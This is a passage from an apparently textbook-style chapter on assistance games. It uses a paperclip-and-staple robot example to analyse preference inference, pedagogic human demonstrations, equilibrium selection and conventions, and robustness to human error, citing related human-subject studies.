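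The robot ends up with the mixing plan, so it ignores the human's pick even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A human with θ = 0.1 who makes two staples gets $51.80 in total, while the copying plan would have given them 92 staples, worth $82.80. The wrong prior costs an average of $17.50 across all humans.

Repeating the evidence would not help, because the robot's prior gives zero probability to values below 0.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability of those values stays at zero however many staples this human makes.

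A small amount of doubt about the range can fix the problem. If the robot gave a weight of 97 percent to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and 3 percent to the full range from 0 to 1, its mean after two staples would fall from 0.45 to 0.444, just under the cut-off of 4/9. It would then respond to two staples by making 90 staples, and to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. A weight of 3 percent is enough only because 0.45 is close to the cut-off. With a starting range of 0.45 to 0.55, the robot would need to give the full range a weight of about 14 percent.

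A wrong prior changes the robot's batch only if it moves the posterior mean across a cut-off, so its effect also depends on the human's strategy. When the human splits the range into thirds, only someone with θ below 1/3 makes two staples. After seeing two staples, the robot has a posterior mean below the 4/9 cut-off under any prior that allows such values, so it makes 90 staples even if the prior is badly wrong about how common those people are.

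The prior may also leave out something the human cares about. Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that receives orders from a human and can depart from them when it expects to do better. If the robot's model of the human's preferences is missing something that matters to them, the robot continues indefinitely to take suboptimal actions with positive probability. An office robot would have this problem with someone who cared about the color of the paperclips, because no value of θ describes that person.

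## How the human chooses when the robot will draw conclusions

A literal human makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below, and the robot's best response is the copying plan. But a human who knows that the robot will copy them has a reason to stop being literal. Two staples now lead to 90 more, so the human is really choosing between three much larger bundles:

- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.
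- 51 of each, worth $51.00 for every θ, because 51θ + 51(1−θ) = 51.
- 92 staples, worth 92(1−θ).

The mixed bundle is better than 92 paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. It is better than 92 staples when 92(1−θ) is less than 51, so when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. The human's best response to the copying plan is therefore to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, one staple and one paperclip when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and two paperclips when θ is above 51/92.

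A pedagogic human chooses with the robot's inference and response in mind. For the human with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth $1.02 and one of each is worth $1.00, so making one of each gives up two cents. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, instead of 90 staples, worth $45.90, which raises the total from $46.92 to $51.00.

This human likes staples slightly more, but picking one of each gives the robot a much better estimate of θ than picking two staples. A robot that expects a literal human estimates θ as 0.5 after seeing one of each and 0.25 after seeing two staples. The true value is 0.49, so the human isn't misleading the robot by making the pick that is slightly worse in itself.

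### Checking the robot's side

The copying plan was the best response to a literal human, and this human is no longer literal. For the pair to be an equilibrium, the plan also has to be the best response to the new thresholds. Under a uniform prior, the robot's three information sets now look like this:

| Human's pick | Range of θ left | Mean | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
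| (0,2) | 0 to 41/92 | 0.223 | $20.05 | $50.00 | **$69.95** |
| (1,1) | 41/92 to 51/92 | 0.500 | $45.00 | **$50.00** | $45.00 |
| (2,0) | 51/92 to 1 | 0.777 | **$69.95** | $50.00 | $20.05 |

The robot should still copy the human's pick, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the pair of strategies is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, though the game has others. About 11 percent of humans make one of each, so Bayes' rule now determines the robot's belief after every pick, unlike with the literal human.

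The copying plan was not subgame perfect when the robot knew that θ was 0.49. But a robot that can't see θ has to choose one batch for everyone who makes two staples. Most of those people like staples a lot more than paperclips, so 90 staples is the right response for the group as a whole. The human with θ = 0.49 avoids that response by not making two staples.

The human's thresholds are slightly inside the robot's cut-offs of 4/9 and 5/9. A human with θ = 0.445 would prefer the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth $50 to them, over 90 staples, which are worth $49.95. But to get that, they would have to make one of each themselves and lose 11 cents to gain five, so they make two staples instead.

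That calculation changes if the robot does more with what it learns. If it made the same batch every day, the five cents would cover the cost by the third day. Hadfield-Menell's thesis makes a similar point about a coffee machine. A first-time user can order today's drink or spend five minutes telling the machine what kinds of coffee they like. Hadfield-Menell notes that only the value of future cups can justify the five minutes, and that the user gains nothing by informing a machine that already has this information.

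### What teaching is worth

Averaging over all values of θ shows how much the human's teaching adds:

| Human | Robot | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Ignores the pick and makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
| Literal | Copies the pick | $69.00 |
| Pedagogic | Copies the pick | $69.27 |
| Literal | Sees θ directly | $69.28 |

The literal human always makes the item they prefer, which is worth 75 cents on average under a uniform prior. Their two items are worth $1.50, and if the robot adds a mixed batch, the total is $51.50. If the robot copies the human instead, the two of them make 92 of the preferred item, worth 92 × $0.75 = $69.00.

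The pedagogic human gets the same result as the literal human outside the middle range. Inside it, they gain the difference between $51.00 and the value of 92 of the preferred item. That difference rises linearly from zero at both thresholds to $5.00 at θ = 0.5, so it averages $2.50. The range contains 10/92 of all humans, so the average gain across all humans is 10/92 × $2.50 ≈ $0.27. In the last row, the robot's batch is worth $67.78 on average, as calculated earlier, and the human's two items add $1.50.

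Most of the benefit comes from the robot watching at all, which is worth $17.50. Teaching adds only 27 cents, or 0.4 percent, but that is about 98 percent of the 28 cents left to gain after a literal pick. The pedagogic human ends up within a cent of the total they would get if the robot already knew what they wanted.

The gain is small partly because the mixed batch is not much better than the alternatives, even for someone who likes both items equally. Suppose the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50. Copying would still be its best response to the literal human, with an average of $69.00. But the pedagogic human would make one of each whenever θ was between 31/92 and 61/92, which is true of almost a third of all humans. The average gain would then be $2.45, nine times the gain with 50 of each.

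Too much teaching can also lower the payoff. The human who splits the range into thirds makes one of each more often than a human following the equilibrium strategy, and averages $68.11 with the copying robot, 89 cents less than a literal human who makes no effort to teach.

### The theorem on expert demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. They usually assume that the person is doing the task as well as possible, or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "demonstration by expert", and it describes the literal human in the office-supplies game.

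They prove that there are apprenticeship games in which an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects one. If E is the expert strategy and br(E) is the best response to it, the theorem can be written as

br(br(E)) ≠ E.

The theorem is only that such games exist, so the office-supplies game is enough to prove it. In that game, E is the literal strategy, br(E) is the copying plan, and br(br(E)) is the strategy with thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92.

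In some games, the literal human already makes the best choice. If we removed the robot's option to make 50 of each, it could choose only between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. The human would then need to communicate only which item they prefer, and a literal pick does that.

The result is awkward for designers because it holds even when the human is careful and clear-headed. A robot that takes people's behavior literally and responds correctly to it gives them a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less immediate reward. They warn that inaccurate assumptions about users notoriously expose bugs in software.

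In the office-supplies game, a robot that wrongly assumes the human is literal still chooses the best batch after every pick, because the copying plan happens to be the best response to both kinds of human. The robot misjudges how likely each pick is and gets some of the means wrong, but not by enough to move any mean across a cut-off.

### A simulated teacher on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation game where each demonstration was a whole path. For the first half of the game, the human steered a robot around a grid while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random square and moved on its own. The reward at each square depended on the square's distance from several fixed points, each with a weight between −1 and 1. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew the weights.

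No people took part. A program played the human, using 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, and gave two demonstrations for each set. In the expert demonstration, it simply collected as much reward as it could. In the teaching demonstration, it chose the path with the highest value of

(reward along the path) − η × (distance from the target features)².

The features of a path record how much time the path spends near each point. The target features are those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to match the target, and the researchers tuned it before the game. The formula approximates the best response, which would have taken too much computation to calculate exactly.

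In one example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there. The robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The teacher visited both areas, which gave the robot a much more accurate picture of the map.

The main measure was regret, meaning the reward the robot lost because it acted on its estimate of the weights and not on the true ones:

| Number of points | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after teaching demonstration |
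|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Teaching reduced regret by 98 percent with three points and by 73 percent with ten. With ten points, the robot's estimate of the rewards was still almost as far from the true rewards as before (13.3 compared with 15.3). The robot seems to have learned the parts that mattered for choosing where to go.

These gains are much larger than the 0.4 percent in the office-supplies game, though they aren't directly comparable because regret measures only the robot's performance and leaves out the reward that the teacher gave up during the demonstration. The expert's path was also a poor lesson in this game, because it showed the robot one good place when the robot might later start somewhere else. The office robot, by contrast, can already learn most of what it needs to know from a literal pick of two staples.

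Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expected random movement learned nothing from the path. One that expected perfection also had trouble, because many weights lead to the same best path and the teacher had no way to distinguish them for the robot. The office robot has a similar problem with literal humans, since all those with θ below 0.5 make two staples.

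The simulation shows how much a teacher could achieve if they knew how the robot learned and could calculate a good path. It does not test whether real people try to do this.

### Do people teach through their choices?

People change their behavior when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to move through a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the right goal. The other half had to show a partner which goal was right, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. Although reaching the goal already revealed the answer, the second group more often took a path that pointed away from the other goals. For the two goals where the path could make a difference, they did this in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 in the first group.

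A second experiment, also with 60 people, was closer to the office-supplies game because it involved preferences. The grid had three colors of tile, and each color was either safe or lost the player two points. People who knew that a learner would see their moves crossed more kinds of safe tile and revisited squares more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching. It learned the true values better from the people who were showing. In the theorem, too, a robot that expects an expert does better with a teacher.

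But the learner was supposed to be another person, and teaching barely lowered scores, since walking in circles over safe tiles lost no points. The two groups won about the same amount, whereas the human with θ = 0.49 has to give up some reward to teach the robot.

Better evidence on that comes from the ultimatum game, a version of Andy and Barb's sharing game played with money, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. About half learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but treated fair offers the same. In a second experiment, people did this even when only others would face the AI.

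So people will pay to influence what a machine learns, at least when the price is low. Participants received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam with every offer, and this reminder that somebody was watching may have caused some of the effect.

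Users of recommendation systems have a problem more like the one in the office-supplies game, because the system responds to a choice by recommending more of the same. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish a naive user, who does whatever is best at the moment, from a strategic user, who also considers future recommendations. They built a music player and tested it with 750 people. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it mainly used listening time.

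In the survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said that they acted strategically on the platforms they normally used. Some reported ignoring things they liked because they didn't want too many similar recommendations, a sacrifice that clicking a button didn't require. The human with θ = 0.49 reasons the same way, because they like staples slightly more but don't want 92 of them. The survey is weaker evidence than the button clicks because Cen and colleagues relied on people's own accounts.

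### How well people teach

The pedagogic human in the game departs from the literal choice by working out the robot's response to each pick and choosing the pick with the highest total. People seem to do this much less consistently.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalyzed the colored-tile data to see which model described each person better. The literal model was better for 89.7 percent of the people who were only doing the task. The pedagogic model was better for 70.0 percent of those with a learner to teach. The other 30 percent looked more literal, even though they had a financial reason to teach.

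Some people change their behavior in a way that doesn't help them when an AI will learn from it. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers, and some would later make offers to it themselves. Their best strategy was to accept unfair offers, which would earn them money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The paper concludes that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

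People may also keep their changed behavior after it has stopped serving its purpose. In five studies with roughly 200 to 300 participants each (WashU, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, 2024), people again adjusted their choices to train an AI to be fair, and they kept making the adjusted choices when they came back to play without training anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, describe this as a habit. A pedagogic human, by contrast, would go back to being literal as soon as the robot stopped learning, because giving up two cents makes sense only if it changes the robot's batch.

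People sometimes depart from the best action for reasons other than teaching. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts who guided a robot through adding toppings to ice cream. Many of the demonstrations were inefficient, partly because people made mistakes with the controls and partly because they were trying things out.

Practice may close some of the gap. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The guidance came from machine teaching, which calculates the examples that would help a learner most. It improved the robot's learning by 89 percent on the movement people had practiced teaching and by 70 percent on movements they hadn't. That fits the prediction that experienced users will teach, but it also suggests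 that a robot shouldn't assume a new user will.

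## Several equilibria and which one the pair reaches

The copying robot and the pedagogic human are in equilibrium because each pick leads to a different batch and the human knows which one. This doesn't depend on two staples leading to 90 more staples. If the robot answered two staples with 90 paperclips, people who wanted paperclips and knew this would make two staples.

### Six matchings

There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the three picks one-to-one with the three batches. Under a uniform prior, every one of them gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

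| After (2,0) | After (1,1) | After (0,2) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | $69.27 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | $69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | $69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | $68.53 |
| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | $68.53 |
| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | $68.28 |

The first row pairs the copying plan with its pedagogic human, and we call this the natural matching. The last row is the reversed matching.

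The check is the same for all six. Given the robot's plan, humans who strongly prefer staples make whichever pick leads to 90 staples, those who strongly prefer paperclips make whichever pick leads to 90 paperclips, and those in between make the remaining pick. The human's own two items shift the boundaries between these groups only slightly. The lower boundary is always between 0.44 and 0.45, and the upper one between 0.55 and 0.56. The mean of θ is therefore about 0.22, 0.50 or 0.78, depending on the pick, and the robot's best response to each pick is the batch that the humans who made it wanted.

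### Why the reversed matching survives

In the reversed matching, the human chooses among these bundles:

- (2,0) followed by 90 staples, worth 2θ + 90(1−θ) = 90 − 88θ.
- (1,1) followed by 50 of each, worth $51.00.
- (0,2) followed by 90 paperclips, worth 90θ + 2(1−θ) = 2 + 88θ.

One of each is the best pick when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88 (about 0.443 and 0.557). Outside that range, the total rises steadily from $51.00 at the boundary to $90.00 for someone who wants only one kind of item, so it averages $70.50. The overall average is 78/88 × $70.50 + 10/88 × $51.00 ≈ $68.28, or 99 cents less than in the natural matching.

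Neither player can recover the 99 cents by switching alone. A human with θ = 0.9 makes two staples and gets $81.20 in total. If they made two paperclips instead, their own items would be worth $1.60 more, but the robot would make 90 staples, worth $9.00, instead of 90 paperclips, worth $81.00. The robot can't gain by switching either. The mean of θ among people who make two staples is 0.78, so 90 paperclips are worth $70.06 on average and 90 staples are worth $19.94.

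The reversed matching remains an equilibrium because the human's two items are worth so little compared with the robot's 90. Suppose the human made k items instead of two, with the mixed pick split evenly, while the robot's batches stayed the same. Someone who cared only about paperclips would get 90 dollars by making k staples and 50 + k/2 dollars by making the mixed pick, so the reversed matching would still be an equilibrium until k reached 80.

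Hadfield-Menell describes a similar symmetry in a game where a human and a robot choose repeatedly among several slot machines. The human suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees whether it pays. If the human suggests the same machine after a win and a different one after a loss, the robot can work out every result from the suggestions. The opposite rule would be just as informative to a robot that knew it, but disastrous with one that expected the first rule. In versions where the human's own choices also get played, the symmetry breaks because leaving a machine after a win directly lowers the expected payoff. The human's paperclips and staples also have direct value, which makes the reversed matching worse but does not eliminate it as an equilibrium.

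### When the two use different matchings

The much larger danger is that the human and the robot follow different matchings. Suppose the human follows the natural matching and the robot follows the reverse one. A human with θ = 0.1 makes two staples, expecting a total of $82.80, but the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is $10.80.

People in the middle range still get $51.00, because under both matchings the robot responds to one of each with 50 of each. For everyone else, the total ranges from $2.00 at the extremes to $41.22 at the thresholds, with an average of $21.61. The overall average is 82/92 × $21.61 + 10/92 × $51.00 ≈ $24.80. If the human uses the reversed matching and the robot copies, the average is $23.87.

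A robot that ignored the human and always made 50 of each would do far better, averaging $51.50 if the human made whichever item they preferred. Reading the human correctly earns almost $18 more than that, and reading them in reverse earns almost $27 less. A robot that knows the human is using one of these two matchings should therefore copy the human's pick only if it is at least 60 percent sure the human is using the natural one.

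The human has a similar problem if they don't know which of the two matchings the robot follows. Making one of each guarantees them $51.00. For someone with θ = 0.1, making two staples has a higher expected total only if the robot is more than 56 percent likely to copy them. Someone less confident than that should make one of each despite strongly preferring staples, and the robot then learns nothing about that preference.

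### A pick that nobody makes

Each of the six matchings uses all three of the human's picks. In another equilibrium, the human never makes one paperclip and one staple. The robot responds to two paperclips with more paperclips and to two staples with more staples. If the human did make one of each, the robot would respond with 90 paperclips.

Making one of each would then lead to 91 paperclips and one staple, worth 1 + 90θ. This is worth less than 92 paperclips when θ is above 0.5, and less than 92 staples when θ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three picks are worth $46.00, so the human gains nothing by making one of each. The human therefore makes two of whichever item they prefer, as the literal human does, and the average total is $69.00.

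So literal picks can be part of an equilibrium. The theorem on expert demonstrations still holds, because it assumes a robot that takes one of each as a sign that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixed batch. Here the robot would take the same pick as a sign that the human wants paperclips, and a mean θ of 5/9 or more would justify its response. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out this belief, because the pick has probability zero in this equilibrium.

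Game theorists have proposed stricter rules for such beliefs, which they call refinements. The *intuitive criterion*, which Cho and Kreps introduced in 1987, gives zero probability to types that could never gain from the unexpected move. In this equilibrium, it works as follows:

- If the robot answered one of each with 90 items of a single kind, no human would gain by making that pick.
- If it answered with 50 of each, the total would be $51.00. That is an improvement only for people with θ between 41/92 and 51/92.
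- The robot must therefore believe that θ is in this range. The whole range lies between the robot's cut-offs of 4/9 and 5/9, so 50 of each is the best batch for any such belief.
- A human with θ = 0.5 would then gain $5.00 by making one of each, so the equilibrium fails the test.

Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, study unexpected moves of this sort, where the same group of types gains whatever the receiver believes about that group. Choosing one of each is a credible deviation in their sense because every type strictly inside the range gains and no type outside it does.

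A stricter refinement, condition D1, lets the robot attribute an unexpected move only to the types with the most to gain from it. D1 comes from *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987), which also defined a weaker version called divine equilibrium. A human with θ = 0.5 would gain from making one of each if there were any chance that the robot would respond with the mixed batch, while all other types would need a higher chance. D1 therefore requires the robot to believe that θ is exactly 0.5, which also leads it to make 50 of each.

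Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describes the imaginary speech behind the intuitive criterion. In effect, the human says, "I made one of each, and I would have no reason to do that unless I were someone who could gain." The economist Joseph Stiglitz objects that if people can make such speeches, the speeches belong in the game. They would add another move to the tree, which the robot would also need a way to interpret.

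One alternative Wolitzky lists is to assume that the receiver sees signals with some noise. Suppose the robot's camera mistakes one pick in a hundred for one of each, whatever the human made. The robot would then occasionally see one of each, and the mean of θ among the people whose picks looked that way would be 0.5. The robot would respond by making 50 of each, and people with θ close to 0.5 would start to make one of each on purpose.

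None of these refinements helps choose among the six matchings. Because people use every pick in all six, Bayes' rule already determines the robot's beliefs. The refinements exclude an equilibrium worth $69.00 but allow the reversed matching, which is worth 72 cents less.

### Can the robot ignore the human?

A robot that makes the same batch after every pick is never in equilibrium. The human's choice would then affect only their own two items, so they would pick literally, and the robot would do better by copying them.

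This differs from a game with costless messages, which economists call *cheap talk*. Suppose the human made nothing and instead pressed one of three free buttons. If the robot always made 50 of each, the human would have no reason to prefer any button and could press one at random. The press would then give the robot no information, so the robot would be right to ignore it. Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk* that such games always have this kind of equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium. In the button game, it would be worth $50.00.

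The human's two items are worth at most $2.00, but that is enough to rule out babbling and break the ties among the six one-to-one matchings. If the human instead pressed buttons with no value of their own, each of these matchings would average $67.78, the most a robot that knew θ could achieve by itself.

A related question is whether everyone could make the same pick, which game theorists call *pooling*. Suppose everyone made one of each and the robot answered with 50 of each, for $51.00. The robot's response to two paperclips would have to be unattractive to everyone, and no single batch is:

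- 90 paperclips would attract people who wanted only paperclips, who would get $92.00.
- 90 staples would attract people who wanted only staples, who would get $90.00.
- 50 of each would attract everyone with θ above 0.5, because they would prefer to make two paperclips themselves.

The other two picks fail in the same way, so there is no pooling equilibrium if the robot always gives the same response to the same pick.

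A robot that randomizes can make pooling work. Suppose it answers two paperclips with 50 of each 97.8 percent of the time and with 90 staples otherwise. Someone who wanted only staples would expect $50.88 from making two paperclips, and someone who wanted only paperclips would expect $50.90. Anyone else would expect an amount in between, so everyone would still make one of each. The robot would treat two staples the same way, with 90 paperclips as the rare response.

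Even D1 allows this equilibrium, because the robot can believe that an unexpected pick came from one of the two extreme types. But it is hard to see how a robot would arrive at it. After two paperclips, the robot's mean of θ would have to be exactly 4/9 to leave it indifferent between the two batches, and it would have to choose the mixed batch between 97.5 and 98 percent of the time.

Babbling can still appear when a human has several equally good ways to act. Hadfield-Menell proves that one equilibrium of an assistance game can be worth less than another, with an example in which a robot watches a human take a route through a grid. Two types of human disagree only about whether lava is good or bad, and lava makes no difference during the demonstration. The human has at least two equally good routes. If they choose between these at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and later has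 to guess whether to enter an area that contains it. The human can't fix this alone, because the robot ignores the choice of route. The human and the robot would both do better if one route meant "likes lava" and the other meant "dislikes lava." Hadfield-Menell points out that it is easy to construct equally good solutions in which the robot interprets the human's behavior in opposite ways.

### Signals as conventions

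The philosopher David Lewis studied this problem in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts one of his examples, the lantern signal to Paul Revere. A church sexton puts zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry to tell Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Revere then goes home or gives the appropriate warning. As in the office-supplies game, one person has information, both want the same response to it, and there are six one-to-one ways to assign the signals.

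Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have followed if everyone else had, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Any of the six matchings could be a convention in this sense. People in one office could use the natural matching while people next door used the reversed one, and nobody in either office would have a reason to change alone.

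### How a pair might settle on one equilibrium

Two players who both follow the rule of choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoff will coordinate. Of the equilibria described here, that is the natural matching, which has the highest average payoff. However, the rule gives neither player a reason to expect the other to follow it. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hares gets 1 regardless, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is the best equilibrium, but a hunter who thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to hunt stag should hunt hares. A human who doubts the robot will copy them has the same reason to make one of each.

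The highest payoff also can't determine the choice when several equilibria tie for it, as they do with free buttons or lanterns. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to derive a unique choice from rationality alone in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (1988). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two friends who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants can't break the tie this way. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, each friend chooses at random, so they miss each other half the time.

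People often do better than that. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Lewis used the same idea, which he called salience, to explain how conventions begin. Making more of what the human made seems like the salient response in the office-supplies game, and it also has the highest payoff.

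Philosophers have criticized this explanation. Margaret Gilbert argues that nobody has a reason to choose an option just because it stands out, since nobody can assume that the others will choose it. Brian Skyrms asks how it becomes common knowledge that everyone will choose the salient option. Schönherr argues that salience reasoning works only for players who suspend judgment about what others believe people will do.

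Another problem is that different things may stand out to the human and the robot. Even between people, copying isn't always the natural response. Someone who makes two staples might mean that the staples are taken care of and the other person should make paperclips. In a kitchen, a helper who sees the cook chopping onions usually starts on something else.

If the pair has worked together before, precedent could determine which equilibrium they reach. Lewis thought that a solution becomes more salient each time people use it, so even an accidental choice can become a convention. Robert Sugden objects that past behavior fits many patterns, and the players have to agree on which one to continue. Suppose the human has made two staples every day for a month and the robot has always responded with 90 staples. This record fits both the copying plan and a plan of making 90 staples whatever the human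 does. The two plans differ only when the human makes two paperclips or one of each item. Precedent can also preserve a bad solution, since a pair that started with the reversed matching would have a month of evidence for continuing it. In Skyrms's models of repeated play, chance differences in how the players start out determine which signaling system they reach.

The players could also agree on a matching in advance. The classic objection comes from the origin of language, where, as Bertrand Russell remarked, speechless elders could hardly have met to agree on what to call a cow. This is not much of a problem for an office robot, because its manual can state in plain English that the robot will make more of whatever the human makes. If the human reads and believes this, the robot's plan is fixed, and the human faces an ordinary decision tree. The agreement fails if the human never reads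 the manual, or if the robot learned its plan from data and the manual's description of that plan is wrong.

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of strategies as the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. They write that calculating this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real robot also has to deal with uncertainty about what the human will do. The calculation assumes that a designer could program both players, which they call clearly infeasible, though they suggest that the result might help train people to be better teachers. They leave for future work the question of how two independent players arrive at matching strategies.

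## When the human errs or reasons differently than the robot assumes

So far, the human has always chosen what they meant to choose and has usually reasoned as the robot expected. Real people press the wrong button, misjudge what they want, or reason in ways the robot's designer did not foresee.

### A human who slips

Suppose the human follows the natural matching, but with probability ε makes one of the other two picks instead, each equally often. A robot that sees two paperclips then has to consider three groups. Out of every 92 humans:

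- 41 want paperclips (mean θ of 0.777) and make two with probability 1−ε.
- 10 are in the middle range (mean 0.5) and make two paperclips with probability ε/2.
- 41 want staples (mean 0.223) and also make two paperclips with probability ε/2.

Weighting each group's mean by how often it makes two paperclips gives the robot's new mean:

m = [41(1−ε) × 0.777 + (ε/2) × (10 × 0.5 + 41 × 0.223)] ÷ [41(1−ε) + (ε/2) × 51]

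= (31.86 − 24.80ε) ÷ (41 − 15.5ε).

The robot should make 90 paperclips as long as m is above 5/9. Setting m equal to 5/9 gives 16.19ε = 9.09, so the limit is ε ≈ 0.56.

| ε | Mean after (2,0) | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | **$69.95** | $50.00 | $20.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.710 | **$63.89** | $50.00 | $26.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.631 | **$56.76** | $50.00 | $33.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.536 | $48.23 | **$50.00** | $41.77 |
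| 0.8 | 0.421 | $37.85 | $50.00 | **$52.15** |

The same limit applies to two staples. After one paperclip and one staple, the mean stays at 0.5 for every ε, because slips come equally from humans who prefer paperclips and humans who prefer staples. Up to that limit, the copying plan is therefore the best response, even to a human who errs more than half the time. The limit is so high because slips are split between two picks, so the intended pick remains the most likely one until ε reaches 2/3, when all three picks are equally likely. When ε is above about 0.76, two paperclips are strong enough evidence of a preference for staples that the robot should make 90 staples.

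The human also has no reason to change what they intend while ε is below 2/3, because aiming for the best pick still gives the highest expected total. The pair of strategies therefore remains an equilibrium up to ε = 0.56. The average total is $69.27 − $32.41ε, so a human who slips one time in ten loses $3.24 on average, far more than the 27 cents that teaching adds. This assumes that the human can't correct a slip before the robot acts.

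One can also treat the human's pick as an order to make more of the same. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. In the office-supplies game, the two robots behave identically until ε passes 0.56.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

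A fixed error rate treats a person who wants only paperclips as no more careful than someone who barely has a preference. The Boltzmann rule makes expensive mistakes rarer:

probability of a pick = exp(β × value of the pick) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the picks.

The number β measures how strongly value guides the choice. At β = 0, every pick is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the human always makes the best pick, choosing at random if several tie. For a literal human, who looks only at the value of their own two items, the rule gives these probabilities:

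| θ | β | (2,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.49 | 5 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

With β = 5, the human who clearly prefers paperclips rarely errs, while the one with θ = 0.49 chooses almost at random because the best pick is worth only four cents more than the worst.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the rule. Suppose we know only how far a person's average reward falls short of the best possible. Many patterns of choice would fit this fact. The Boltzmann rule is the one with maximum entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond what we know. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

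The payoff scale also matters under this rule. Fixing the combined value of a paperclip and a staple at one dollar was harmless when the human chose exactly, but for a noisy human, doubling both values has the same effect as doubling β. This makes β hard to measure, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration task where the rewards are already known. The survey also describes a hybrid in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90 percent of the time and otherwise choose at random, which adds mistakes at a fixed rate to those that depend on the stakes.

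Copying is also robust to this kind of noise. With a uniform prior and a literal Boltzmann human, it remains the robot's best response as long as β is above about 0.34. At that threshold, a human who values only paperclips makes two of them just 45 percent of the time.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the machine is already loaded with paperclip wire, and everyone with θ above 0.1 makes two paperclips because it is convenient. The mean θ after two paperclips is then 0.55, just below the cut-off for making 90 paperclips, so the robot should make 50 of each item. A robot that attributed every error to Boltzmann noise would make 90 paperclips instead. *Human irrationality* (2021) models several systematic biases separately, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. The literal human is an example of short-sightedness.

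### How much error the robot should expect

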